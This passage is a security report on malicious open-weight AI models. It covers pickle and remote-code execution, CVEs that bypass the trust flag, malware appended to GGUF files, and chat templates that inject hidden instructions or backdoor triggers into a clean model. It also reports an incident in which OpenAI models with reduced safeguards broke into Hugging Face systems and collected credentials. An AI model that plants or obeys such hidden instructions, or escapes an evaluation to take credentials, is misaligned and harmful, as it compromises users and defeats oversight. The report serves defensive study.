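# Malicious open-weight AI models: remote code, chat templates, hidden triggers, and what sandboxes and network audits catch

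## What does a downloaded open-weight model contain, and which parts can act?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, can be downloaded by anyone and run on their own machine. People share these models through websites called hubs, the largest of which is Hugging Face. The download is a bundle of files containing the weights, which determine the model's output, along with settings, text-processing files and sometimes program code. A malicious model is a bundle to which someone has added a payload, meaning harmful code, a harmful instruction or a harmful behaviour. Most parts of the bundle can carry a payload, but some can do much more to the machine than others.

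Hugging Face hosted about 2.1 million models in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*). On 26 November 2026, a scan for the security project Malspark covered all 3,273,389 public model repositories on the site, each a folder that holds one model's files (Düzgün, 2026, *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*). Of these repositories, 226,310 held files in GGUF, a popular single-file format, and together took up 2.56 petabytes (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). Different teams made the two counts, so the growth of more than half in ten months is approximate. Even the January count is far too large for people to review uploads by hand.

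### The files in one repository

Qwen3-8B, a language model with about eight billion parameters from the Chinese company Alibaba, is a fairly typical case. Qwen's repository for it takes up 16.4 GB:

| Files | Size | Purpose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| five .safetensors files | 16.4 GB together | the weights |
| model.safetensors.index.json | 32.9 kB | records which file holds which parameter |
| config.json | 728 bytes | the shape of the model |
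| generation_config.json | 239 bytes | default settings for producing text |
| tokenizer.json, vocab.json, merges.txt | about 16 MB together | the tokenizer's vocabulary and splitting rules |
| tokenizer_config.json | 9.73 kB | tokenizer settings and the chat template |
| README.md, LICENSE, .gitattributes | about 30 kB together | documentation and housekeeping |

The weights make up about 99.9% of the bytes. They do nothing until a program multiplies them with something.

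The configuration file contains plain settings. Qwen3-8B's file lists 36 layers, a vocabulary of 151,936 entries and the name of the model's architecture, or overall structure. Hugging Face's *Loading models* explains that Transformers, the company's widely used loading library, uses that name to select the matching program code, builds a model of the right shape with random numbers, and then replaces those numbers with the downloaded weights. The 728-byte configuration file therefore determines which code handles the other 16 GB. For Qwen3-8B, that code is already part of Transformers, and the repository contains no Python.

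The tokenizer turns text into the numbered pieces, or tokens, that the model works with, and turns the model's output back into text. The chat template turns a conversation into one long string, which must exactly match the format the model saw in training. This step is necessary because language models only continue a sequence of tokens, even if they have been trained for chat, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* explains. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* shows a harmless example, a short exchange with a customer who wants new shoes. The template puts a marker and the speaker's role before each message and a closing marker after it. At the end, it opens a turn for the assistant so that the natural continuation is a reply.

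This formatter is a program. Hugging Face's *Template writing* describes it as written in Jinja, a templating language with Python-like syntax. Jinja supports conditions and loops. In Qwen3-8B, the formatter is stored in tokenizer_config.json, as shown by a user's proposed edits to that file in Hugging Face's *Add assistant mask support to Qwen3-8B*. Someone skimming the file list would take it for settings.

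Other repositories do include Python code. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and a new internal design. A user's copy on Hugging Face contains 118 files totaling 1.56 TB, including Python files for configuration, prompt formatting and image processing. Siddiq and colleagues explain that publishers include code because a settings file can describe a combination of standard layers, but a new kind of layer needs code to apply its weights. If the publisher doesn't supply that code, every user has to rebuild the architecture from scratch.

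The loading software runs such remote code only if the user allows it through a setting called trust_remote_code, the trust flag. According to a user's pull request (a proposed change) on the page of Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, the model came with no Jinja template, and the prompt format existed only in Python code that required the trust flag. Anyone who wanted to avoid running the publisher's code needed a template from somebody else. A third party posted one within hours, but according to the pull request, it departed from Moonshot's format in every conversation that declared tools.

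### Pickle, safetensors and GGUF

The format of a weight file determines what it can carry besides numbers. Developers traditionally saved weights with pickle, a Python format that can run code when software opens the file. Hugging Face's loading guide says pickle is "known to be insecure", and Transformers uses a safetensors version of the weights if the repository has one. Safetensors holds only data. Düzgün notes that its loader also rejects any file whose declared contents do not fill it exactly, so a file with extra bytes appended will not load.

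The llama.cpp project, which develops an inference engine (software that loads and runs models), introduced the GGUF file format in August 2023, according to *GGML Universal File (GGUF)* in PRONOM, the UK National Archives' register of file formats. The specification, ggml's *gguf.md*, requires a single file to contain everything needed to load the model. The file starts with a header, followed by metadata, a table listing the blocks of weights, and the weights themselves. The metadata includes the tokenizer and the chat template.

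A GGUF file is in one way safer than a repository full of Python, because it names its architecture and the engine must already have an implementation of it. In the specification, packing the model's computation into the file appears only as a future extension. But engines read only the byte ranges that the header points to and ignore the rest. Düzgün found that an attacker had used this to append a Windows program after the weights. The model behaved normally, and the program stayed inert until something else extracted and started it.

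### From loading to acting

Using a bundle involves four stages: loading it, rendering the template, generating text, and acting through tools. A different component can do harm at each stage, and each component has different permissions.

Pickle files and remote code can both act while a model is loading, before anyone has asked it a question. They run with the same privileges as any other program the user starts, a point Siddiq and colleagues stress about remote code, so they can reach whatever files, saved passwords and network connections the user's account can reach. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) relays a case from the security company JFrog in which an innocent-looking config.json directed the loading software to hostile Python files. With the trust flag on, these files ran before the software had read any weights. A later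 upload from the same account had no weights, which an attack at this stage does not need.

Before every reply, the engine runs the chat template over the conversation and passes the result to the tokenizer. According to Düzgün, engines written in C++ render the template in a restricted interpreter with no Python behind it, so the template normally cannot touch the operating system. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) mentions an exception, a 2024 flaw in llama-cpp-python, a Python wrapper for llama.cpp, that let a template run code on the machine. Apart from such bugs, a template can only write text, but that text goes into the model's input, where it can take the place of a system instruction, and the user does not see it in the chat window. A tampered tokenizer would also act at this stage, or later when it turns the model's output into readable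 text.

While the model generates text, the weights determine which token comes next. They cannot open a file or a network connection, because their only output is a list of token numbers. Harm at this stage can come only from the text, such as a wrong answer, a link to an attacker's site or a flaw in a piece of code, and only if a person or a program relies on it.

A model can act only as part of an agent, which connects it to tools such as a shell or a browser. Software around the model looks for tool requests in its output and carries them out with whatever permissions the user has given the agent. Output that would only look odd in a chat window can then delete files or send them elsewhere. An agent takes very little work to set up. The hub page for Qwen's own GGUF version of Qwen3-8B has ready-made commands that connect the model to agent programs, and the command for one of them, OpenClaw,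 already includes an option named "accept-risk".

### Code, instructions and behaviour

Payloads come in three kinds, and what a defender can do depends mostly on the kind. The first is code that the computer runs, in a pickle file or in remote code. It usually runs at load time, with the user's permissions, whatever the model outputs. The second is instructions in the model's input, which the chat template typically inserts. These work only if the model follows them, and they can affect things beyond the text only through a person or an agent. The third is behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the weights. It has the same limits as instructions, but there is no text to find, and the weights that produce it look like all the others.

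A backdoor is hidden behaviour that stays dormant until some condition, the trigger, appears in the input. It can come from instructions in the chat template or from behaviour stored in the weights. Fogel and colleagues describe a bundle as a pair (θ, T), where θ is the weights and T is the chat template. Their attack replaces T and leaves θ unchanged. They compare it with an earlier method, Virtual Prompt Injection, which changes θ by further training so that, when the trigger appears, the model behaves as if someone had put an extra instruction before the input. A user would notice the same symptoms in both cases, but restoring the original template removes only the first backdoor.

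Payloads are classified here by what they do, since their location in the bundle can be misleading. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that hid malware in the least significant bits of the weights. That malware is a code payload, even though it is stored in the weights. The GGUF files with a Windows program at the end combined two kinds of payload. The program was code, and the chat template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command that would unpack and start it. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) emphasises that loading the file did not start the program; a person, or an agent with the necessary permission, had to run the command.

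### Who could tamper with a bundle

The original publisher controls the training and every part of the download, so it could plant any of the three kinds of payload. Siddiq and colleagues add that publishers also create risks accidentally by shipping careless code that others can exploit.

Someone who hijacks the publisher's account can also replace any file, and inherits the account's badges, download counts, and users who have already decided to turn on the trust flag. Hugging Face's loading guide recommends that users of custom code pin the exact version they load, so that later changes do not reach them. This protects against a later hijacking if the pinned version was clean.

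A third party can copy a model and upload it again without any access to the publisher. The attack that Fogel and colleagues describe requires only the ability to publish a file. Some reposters impersonate the publisher. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that in May 2026 an account resembling OpenAI's copied the description of an OpenAI model almost word for word and added a program that fetched password-stealing software. The repository passed 200,000 downloads before Hugging Face removed it.

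Tampering can also happen between the upload and the user's machine. Siddiq and colleagues list compromised mirrors and altered copies in a local cache, both of which leave the original repository clean. Tampering could also happen on the hub itself. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, recalls that AI agents hacked Hugging Face earlier in 2026, though the hack alone is not evidence that anyone altered a model.

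The reposter is probably the hardest of these people to avoid, because most reposting is useful. Developers of large models usually publish the weights at full precision, in files too big for many computers. Volunteers then quantize them, which means storing each number with fewer bits. Qwen3-8B takes up 16.4 GB in its original 16-bit version and 8.72 GB in *Qwen3-8B-MLX-8bit*, an 8-bit version from another account, LM Studio Community. Some publishers, including Qwen, release quantized versions themselves, but Fogel and colleagues find that users rely heavily on community members for them. In April 2026 they counted more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories on Hugging Face, where GGUF accounted for about 89.5% of quantized releases.

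People repost models for other reasons as well. In Hugging Face's *Duplicate from moonshotai/Kimi-K2.6*, a user copied an entire Moonshot repository, including its template and Python files. Hugging Face's *Qwen Fixed Chat Templates* is a third party's set of fixes for errors in Qwen's official templates, and had reached version 22.3. For the Kimi K3 pull request, a contributor wrote a template for that model and tested it against Moonshot's Python on 24,000 randomly generated conversations. Another user then put a variant of it into a GGUF conversion, so people who run that conversion depend on a template that Moonshot did not write, though as far as anyone can tell it works well. Quantizing also changes the weights, so a user who compares a reposted model with the original should expect both the weights and the template to differ, even when everyone involved is honest.

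## How can loading a model run a stranger's code?

Pickle files and remote code can both, by design, run a stranger's program when a model loads. Users can refuse both. PyTorch, the framework underneath most open-weight models, can open pickles in a restricted mode, and the trust flag controls remote code. Refusing is worth doing but doesn't fully protect users, because in 2025 and 2026 security researchers found several flaws that let a repository run code or write files without the user's consent.

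### What happens when software opens a pickle

When Python saves an object as a pickle, it writes a list of instructions for rebuilding that object. When the file is loaded, a small interpreter that comes with Python carries them out. According to *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025), most instructions create something simple, such as a number or a list, and put it on a stack. Others import a function from any Python module on the machine, or call a function with arguments stored in the file. When the list ends, whatever is on top of the stack is the loaded object.

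Pickle allows function calls because some objects can't be rebuilt without them. Kellas and colleagues give the example of a library whose tensors, the arrays of numbers that hold a model's weights, register a function that reads those numbers from disk. When someone opens the pickle, Python calls the function and puts the result where the tensor belongs. But Python doesn't check which function the file specifies, so an attacker can substitute one that passes a command to the operating system. The command runs before loading finishes, so inspecting the loaded model is too late to stop it, and the model may still work normally.

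Security researchers have warned about this since 2011, yet pickle is still common. Kellas and colleagues surveyed Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads ten times between January 2023 and March 2025. In the last survey, which covered 16,661 repositories, about 44.9% contained a pickle, and 21% offered models only in that format. The pickle-only models included 29 of the 100 most downloaded and more than 500 from Meta, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Intel. Together, the pickle-only repositories had over 400 million downloads a month. The last survey is now 21 months old and covers popular models of every kind, so the share among new language models is probably lower.

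Repositories with both a pickle and a safetensors version had another 1.7 billion monthly downloads. Publishers often keep the old pickle for compatibility, and software other than Transformers may still open it.

### What weights-only loading changes

PyTorch introduced weights-only loading in late 2022 and made it the default in version 2.6. The file is still a pickle, and PyTorch still runs its instructions, but in a restricted interpreter that can import only a short list of approved functions. Loading stops if the instructions call for any other import. According to *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues, 2025), a file opened this way can supply tensors and basic values but not the model's code. The user has to get that code elsewhere, usually from an installed library.

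The restriction also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues traced the functions that pickles called in 1,426 of the most popular pickle-only repositories. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, at least one pickle needed a function not on the list. Those repositories had 79.6 million downloads in the survey's final month. Many of the missing functions came from reputable libraries, including Transformers itself. Users can add functions to the list, but must judge for themselves which are safe.

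Sometimes a library's maintainers turn off weights-only loading, PyTorch's safe default, for their users. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this inside its own loading function because its models would not load otherwise, so users who rely on the default don't get it. One flair model, which picks out names in English text, had over a million downloads, and Hugging Face's scanner marked some of its imports as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues had to read through the model's operations and then flair's source code to establish that it was harmless, which few users would do for every model.

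PickleBall, a tool built by Kellas and colleagues, analyzes a library's source code to infer which functions its models should need, and blocks all others. In their tests on 252 harmless and 84 malicious models, it blocked every malicious one and loaded 79.8% of the harmless ones, more than weights-only loading did. They acknowledge that an attacker might still misuse the permitted functions.

Weights-only loading has also had a serious flaw. In *One Line. Zero Warnings. Full Compromise*, Pluto Security cites CVE-2025-32434, published in April 2025. (A CVE number identifies a flaw in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.) The flaw let a specially made file run any code in PyTorch even with the restriction on. The US National Vulnerability Database rated its severity at 9.8 out of 10. Users who rely on the restriction therefore also need a recent version of PyTorch.

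Other frameworks draw the line in other places. Digregorio and colleagues compared the loading methods of five popular ones, and these are the main cases:

| Loading method | Can the file rebuild the whole model? | Can the file run code? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | usually | yes, by design |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | no | restricted to approved functions |
| Keras, safe mode off | yes | yes, by design |
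| Keras, safe mode on | usually | restricted; blocks embedded Python functions |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | yes | yes, by design |
| scikit-learn with pickle | yes | yes, by design |
| scikit-learn with Skops | usually | restricted; the user must approve unfamiliar types |
| XGBoost with JSON | yes, apart from some training settings | the file holds no executable code |

Digregorio and colleagues then examined by hand the loading methods that are advertised as secure and can still rebuild a complete model. They found six previously unknown flaws that each let a file run arbitrary code, including the first officially recognised flaws in Keras's safe mode. The affected formats store models as data, often as JSON, a plain-text format for settings. But if the loading software calls functions named in that text, the text can do much of what a pickle does. Safetensors avoids most of this problem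 because it stores only the weights and does not describe a program.

### Why some models need remote code

The trust flag covers a more open arrangement, in which the configuration file names the Python files that define the model. With the flag on, Transformers imports those files. Importing a Python file runs it, so a harmful command can take effect before the software has built any part of the model.

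As with Kimi K3, publishers usually include this code because their architecture is new to the library. Siddiq and colleagues give the example of a new positional encoding, which keeps track of word order. Other cases are a new attention mechanism, which determines how the model relates different parts of its input, and unusual preprocessing or optimisations for particular hardware. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, came with Python files of this kind. Developers often ask a library's maintainers to add a new architecture to the library itself, which removes the need for remote code.

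In January 2026 Siddiq and colleagues published counts of repositories with custom code on five hubs. They included a repository if it had a custom-code tag or contained files with names that loaders look for. For OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library, they included every repository. The last two columns show the percentage of repositories with custom code that were flagged by Bandit and Semgrep, programs that check code for risky patterns without running it.

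| Hub | Repositories | With custom code | Flagged by Bandit | Flagged by Semgrep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 (1.74%) | 7.70% | 4.60% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 (3.20%) | 31.92% | 4.54% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 (4.65%) | 6.73% | 15.94% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 (100%) | 75.00% | 12.50% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 (100%) | 46.15% | 38.46% |

Most people could therefore leave the trust flag off and still load nearly everything on Hugging Face. The exceptions are repositories with custom code, and 64.4% of those are for generating text, the kind of model readers are most likely to want. Dozens of new custom-code repositories appeared each month in late 2022, and the monthly number peaked at 4,898 in April 2025. Siddiq and colleagues attribute that peak to Meta's Llama 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3, which came out that month and prompted many derivatives.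 The timing fits, but the explanation is uncertain because Qwen3-8B's own repository contains no Python.

The five counts also overlap, since some of the same code has probably been counted twice. OpenCSG gained 3,863 custom-code repositories in August 2024, which Siddiq and colleagues attribute to a new feature for copying repositories from other sites in bulk.

### What the code contained

The custom-code repositories held 128,487 Python files, many of them old scripts or utilities that never run when someone loads the model. Siddiq and colleagues therefore traced which functions call which, starting from the files that loaders open first, and found 67,009 files that might run at load time. Python code can import other code chosen only at run time, so the trace will have missed some files, and they treat their results as a lower bound.

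Most of what the analysers flagged in these files was poor coding, with no sign of malice. On Hugging Face, 78% of Bandit's findings were uses of Python's "assert" statement to check conditions, which is bad practice in finished software but gives an attacker very little. CodeQL, another analyser, flagged 5.16% of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, and more than 98% of its alerts were for code that might reveal secrets through the time it takes to compare them.

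Some of these alerts are probably false. Security tools tend to treat a variable called "token" as a password or access key, but in language-model code a token is usually a piece of text. That could account for many of CodeQL's warnings about secrets, and for the 10,097 "hard-coded passwords" that Bandit reported on Hugging Face. Siddiq and colleagues do not test this explanation. They cite an earlier measurement in which about 91% of Bandit's findings were correct, but that figure may not apply to code that uses "token" to mean text. The two analysers in the table also rank the hubs differently, which suggests that the percentages depend heavily on each tool's rules.

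A smaller group of findings matters more to someone deciding whether to turn the flag on. Semgrep found 1,737 cases on Hugging Face of code that opens data in an unsafe format, mostly pickle. The publisher's code may therefore open a pickle even when the user has chosen safetensors weights. Semgrep also found 517 places where code could run text as a program. Bandit reported 3,803 places where the code downloads further files from Hugging Face in an unsafe way. In those cases, a user cannot see everything that will run by reading the repository.

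Siddiq and colleagues looked for malware with YARA, a tool that searches files for known patterns. It found matches in 2,562 (6.98%) of Hugging Face's custom-code repositories, but 82.5% of the matches were for a 3D graphics file format. Another 8.4% came from two patterns associated with checking for a virtual machine, which malware sometimes does to avoid analysis but legitimate programs also do. The paper's conclusion places most of the "malicious code" in this last category, which doesn't fit these figures. The results section more accurately says that the matches are not clear evidence of malware.

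Remote code on the hubs can still contain malware. According to ThreatRoundup, the credential stealer that JFrog found in November 2026 used remote code. But the January study found that ordinary remote code is often sloppy and often does things that would look alarming in another program, so a user who reads it for warning signs will find many false alarms.

### What developers think the trust flag does

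Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 online discussions about the flag, mostly GitHub issues and proposed code changes. Many users believed that the flag only let the software read a model's metadata, when it lets the publisher's programs run on their machine. Others confused the flag with pinning and thought that choosing a fixed version of a repository also settled whether to trust it, though a pinned version can itself be malicious.

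Some developers also wrongly assumed that the flag works the same way for every model and library. A common complaint was that a model would not load even with the flag on, because software between the developer and the loader had failed to pass the setting along. This was a nuisance for these developers, but a library that fails to pass along a user's permission to run a model's code could also fail to pass along a refusal, and two of the flaws described below are of this kind.

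Many people understood the risk and wanted to avoid remote code. Some benchmark leaderboards forbid the flag. To avoid using it, developers copied repositories and edited the files by hand or changed the loading library, and then had to maintain their private versions. The discussions come from people who had a question or a problem, so they show which misunderstandings exist but not how common they are among all users.

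The hubs give users little help in deciding whether to load a model. Hugging Face shows prominent warnings about the flag, but Siddiq and colleagues note that there is no warning next to the example code that users copy and paste from its model pages. ModelScope warns users only after the download. PyTorch Hub asks for confirmation, and its documentation states that "models are programs". None of the five hubs isolates custom code from the rest of the user's machine during loading.

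Reassuring names add to the confusion. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed machine-learning practitioners and found that security terms and claims in the documentation strongly influenced how safe respondents felt. They tended to trust settings advertised as secure, including the kind in which the researchers had found six flaws.

### Is refusing remote code enough?

A repository should not be able to run its own Python code when the trust flag is off. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that broke or weakened this rule in Transformers and in Diffusers, Hugging Face's library for generating images, video and audio.

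| Flaw | Library | What went wrong | Affected versions | Fixed in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CVE-2026-4372 | Transformers | another feature ran downloaded code without consulting the flag | 4.56.0 to 5.2.x | 5.3.0 (4 March 2026) |
| CVE-2026-5241 | Transformers | the repository could override the user's refusal | 4.53.0 to before 5.5.0 | 5.5.0 |
| FaceHugger (three CVEs) | Diffusers | the consent check and the loading of code were in different steps | before 0.38.0 | 0.38.0 (30 April 2026) |
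| CVE-2026-9856 | Transformers | saving a downloaded component could write files outside the chosen folder | before 5.10.0 | 5.10.0 |
| CVE-2026-80047 | Transformers | the library saved Python files before checking for consent | 4.57.0 to 5.16.1 | 5.17.0 (9 September 2026) |

### A feature that ignored the flag

Kernels are specialised code that speeds up a model's heaviest calculations, usually on a graphics card. Since March 2025, Transformers has been able to download them from Hugging Face as Python packages. Pluto Security found that, from version 4.56.0, a model's configuration file, which any stranger can write, could make the library download and run a package of the attacker's choice. The trust flag covered the Python files that define a model but not kernels, so a user who had left it off saw no warning, and the model loaded normally.

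Pluto Security reported the flaw on 23 February 2026 through huntr, a website that pays for such reports. An automated system closed the report as a duplicate of an unrelated one from 2024, so the researchers also contacted Hugging Face directly. The fix, released on 4 March, stops configuration files from reaching the feature and requires the trust flag for any kernel that does not come from Hugging Face's own kernel collection. Pluto Security approves of the second change but has doubts about the first, which blocks particular settings and allows all others. That works only if the developers have thought of every dangerous setting, so a list of permitted settings would be safer.

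It is hard to estimate how many machines were exposed. Pluto Security counted about 232 million downloads of the vulnerable versions in the 27 weeks before the fix, a figure that SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) repeated. Downloads overstate the number of machines, because automated systems install the same package repeatedly. The flaw also required an optional package that runs kernels, which had only about 1.7 million downloads in the same period, less than 1% of the larger figure. Pluto Security argues that this concentrated the risk, since the optional package is standard on the graphics-card servers where companies keep cloud credentials and training data. That is a fair point about who was exposed, but it doesn't raise the estimate of how many machines were. An attack also required someone to load a malicious model,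 and Pluto Security describes its own demonstration and names no victims.

*CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), lists every version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable. Pluto Security's narrower range is more convincing because Pluto traced the dangerous code to a specific change released on 29 August 2025.

Users were slow to update. Fixed versions did not overtake vulnerable ones in weekly downloads until 5 April, and nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly downloads, or seven to eight million. Pluto Security largely blames the way Hugging Face announced the fix. In the release notes, Hugging Face mentioned "a security vulnerability" in one item about kernels, next to routine repairs, without saying how serious it was. The official CVE record did not appear until 24 May, 81 days after the fix, so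 companies that update only for published security warnings had no reason to update sooner.

### A refusal that the repository could override

CVE-2026-5241 affected LightGlue, a type of model that matches points between two images. LightGlue contains a second model, which Transformers also has to load. For this inner model, the library used the repository's own setting for whether to trust remote code and ignored the user's. GitLab's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) confirms that this could run the attacker's Python even if the user had explicitly refused remote code. According to SentinelOne's *CVE-2026-5241*, the developers stopped passing the repository's setting to the inner load and removed it from LightGlue's configuration.

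Only the LightGlue model type was affected, but users who never meant to run LightGlue were not necessarily safe, because the repository determines which type Transformers loads. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-5241* lists two of the company's commercial products, AI Inference Server and OpenShift AI, among the affected software. Red Hat rates the flaw 7.7 out of 10, assuming an attack would be fairly complicated, while the National Vulnerability Database assumes an easy attack and rates it 9.6. Neither Red Hat nor GitLab estimates how many installations were exposed. A company that installed Transformers 5.3.0 in March to fix the kernel flaw was still vulnerable to this one until it moved to 5.5.0.

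### A check in the wrong place

Zaban and Shani (2026) explain the Diffusers flaws in *FaceHugger*, a report for Zafran Security. Diffusers checked for consent while downloading a model but did not check again when it later loaded the model's code. If the code found at loading differed from the code found during the download, it could run without consent.

Zaban and Shani found two ways for this to happen. In CVE-2026-44827, the check and the loading step used slightly different rules to recognise custom code, so the loading step could accept a file that the check had missed. In CVE-2026-45804, Diffusers fetched and checked the configuration, then fetched everything else in a separate request, and the repository could change between the two. The gap was only about 0.3 seconds. The researchers consider it impractical to target a particular download, though on a very popular repository an attacker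 might catch a few users by chance. Anyone who already had all the files was safe from the second flaw.

A GitHub user called Vancir reported three more variants, which share the number CVE-2026-44513. In two of these, the model was already on the user's disk, so the download step and the check inside it never ran. Someone who saved a repository to inspect it before loading the local copy therefore had less protection than someone who loaded it straight from the hub. GitLab's *CVE-2026-44513* (2026) also traces the variants to the position of the check, and version 0.38.0 moves it to the point where Diffusers loads code. Zaban and Shani put the library's downloads at about seven million a month, but that figure covers all versions and does not show how many people were still running a vulnerable one.

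Zaban and Shani also describe a related weakness in Transformers that affects users who turn on the trust flag, even if they have first read the repository's code and found it harmless. In some cases Transformers then fetches the newest version of the code, which may differ from the version it selected moments earlier. It prints a warning but runs the new version anyway. Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged the problem. Zaban and Shani advise pinning a version, which is clearly right for anyone who has read the code.

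### Files written without consent

A less serious flaw led to more public disagreement. Transformers copied a Python file from the repository into a folder on the user's machine before checking the trust flag. If the user then refused, the code did not run, but the file stayed there. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, notified Hugging Face and four weeks later, on 1 September, published *Hugging Face Transformers library writes remote code to disk prior to consent* (2026). By then there was still no fix, and the company had not replied.

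Hugging Face released a fix eight days later. On 24 September CERT/CC revised the note, correcting the version numbers and adding a statement from the company. Hugging Face confirms the behaviour and rates it 4.3 out of 10. It objects to the 7.8 score from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, because that score implies an attacker could run code, which the trust flag still prevented, according to the note itself.

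CERT/CC also warns that Transformers might later pick up the leftover file while loading a model that the user does trust. Hugging Face replies that the file's location includes a 40-character code for the exact version of the repository it came from, so a file from one repository cannot take the place of a file from another. It has invited the person who reported the flaw to demonstrate otherwise. Hugging Face is right on the evidence in the note, which contains no example of such a mix-up. The company's explanation is also specific enough that a counterexample would be easy to recognise.

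OSV's *CVE-2026-9856*, an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, describes a flaw that let a repository put its own files outside the folder a user had chosen. This could happen when the user downloaded a tokenizer or a similar component and then saved it. The affected components included some for the Gemma, Phi and Qwen-VL model families. Writing a file does not run it, but a file in the wrong place can replace something that another program runs later, which makes this flaw more dangerous than a stray copy in a cache.

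### How far to rely on the flag

Leaving the flag off remains a sensible default. It blocks the route that publishers use openly to run custom code, which the credential stealer JFrog reported also depended on. Over 98% of Hugging Face's repositories contain no custom code, so they don't need the flag. Together, Transformers 5.17.0 or later and Diffusers 0.38.0 or later include fixes for all the flaws in the table.

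Updating is necessary, but it can introduce new flaws. The kernel flaw arrived in a release meant to tidy up the code. The early file-writing is an even clearer case, because Hugging Face says that versions 4.52 to 4.56.2 checked for consent in the right order and version 4.57.0 reversed it. Transformers changes quickly to support new models, and developers have to remember to check the flag in every new feature that downloads something. Pluto Security concludes that people should treat loading a model as running a program, whatever the settings, and do it on a machine or in a process that holds no valuable credentials.

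In July 2026, a malicious dataset ran code on one of the Hugging Face machines that process uploads, according to Zaban and Shani, who cite the company. The intruder then collected cloud credentials and moved into several internal clusters. OpenAI later said that the intruder was a group of its own models, whose safeguards it had deliberately reduced for an evaluation. Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had altered any public models. Because the attack came through a dataset, it involved no trust flag on a user's machine. But as in the kernel flaw, the software mistakenly treated a stranger's upload as data when some of it could run.

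## What can a chat template or tokenizer do when the weights are clean?

A tampered chat template can add instructions that the user never sees, making an untouched model give false answers, insert links or misuse an agent's tools. Flaws in two Python programs have also let templates run code on the machine. Developers can fix such flaws, but hidden instructions use only features that every engine has to support. A changed tokenizer can alter what the model reads, or what the user and the tools receive, though researchers have measured this much less.

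### An ordinary conversation

Suppose an application holds two messages. The first, from whoever set up the application, has the role "system" and reads "You are a helpful assistant". The second is from the user and reads "How are you". The template labels each message with its role, puts markers around it, and opens a turn for the assistant. The model then fills that turn with a reply such as "I am doing well".

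Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, write each formatted message as

b ⊕ r ⊕ m ⊕ e

where b is the opening marker, r the role, m the message, e the closing marker, and ⊕ joins pieces of text. But a template can also produce b ⊕ r ⊕ s ⊕ m ⊕ e, where s is any text its author chose to add. The chat window still shows only "How are you" and the reply. If s is in the system message, the model has no way to tell it from the operator's own instructions, which developers train models to rank above the user's.

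### Templates that run code

Jinja has a restricted mode, or sandbox, for templates from untrusted sources. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), llama-cpp-python rendered the template from a model's metadata without that mode, which let templates run code. Patrick Peng reported the flaw, and version 0.2.72 fixed it in May 2024.

Nearly two years later, the same mistake turned up in SGLang, an engine for serving models to many users. SGLang's reranking feature, which sorts search results by relevance, also rendered templates without the sandbox. CERT/CC disclosed the flaw in April 2026, and The Hacker News (2026) credits the researcher Stuart Beck with finding it. In CERT/CC's account, quoted in the same article, the victim loads a malicious GGUF file, and its code runs on the server when a request reaches the reranking feature. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-5760* (2026) rates the flaw 9.8 out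 of 10 for severity.

In both cases the template does something that no template should do, so the engine's developers can block it without harming honest models.

### Templates that add instructions

A template can add hidden instructions without escaping its sandbox. It needs only conditions and string handling to check the conversation for a phrase and add text to the front. Legitimate templates need the same features for tool use, reasoning modes and images, and they also output a string. Fogel and colleagues therefore conclude that a system with the 2024 flaw fully patched remains exposed.

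An engine can't simply forbid templates from adding text either, because companies use them to add their own system prompts and safety rules. When Fogel and colleagues combined a safety-minded template with a safety-minded system prompt on seven models, the average refusal rate on 100 jailbreak prompts rose by about 12 percentage points. An attacker's template and a protective one can have the same structure and differ only in the instructions they add.

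The security company Pillar Security described the attack in July 2025. *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) demonstrated it on one model, Microsoft's Phi-4-mini. The tampered copy handled jokes and general questions normally, but when a user asked for a web page, it put a malicious script into the code.

Fogel also found that Hugging Face's page for a GGUF repository displayed only the first file's template. A repository often holds several quantized versions, each with its own template, so a user could read a clean template on the website and then download a file with a different one. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, loaded templates automatically and did not display them in its model browser.

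Hugging Face replied that this was an issue with how its page displays templates, not a vulnerability, and planned no immediate change. LM Studio replied that users are responsible for choosing models they trust. Hugging Face's answer is weak on the display problem because the page could mislead users who were trying to check a template, although no software malfunctions when a template adds text.

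Fogel thinks models that call tools, reason at length or process images are more likely targets. They often need a custom template, so an unusual one attracts little attention. For simpler models, engines can fall back on built-in templates and ignore the one in the file.

### The test on 18 models

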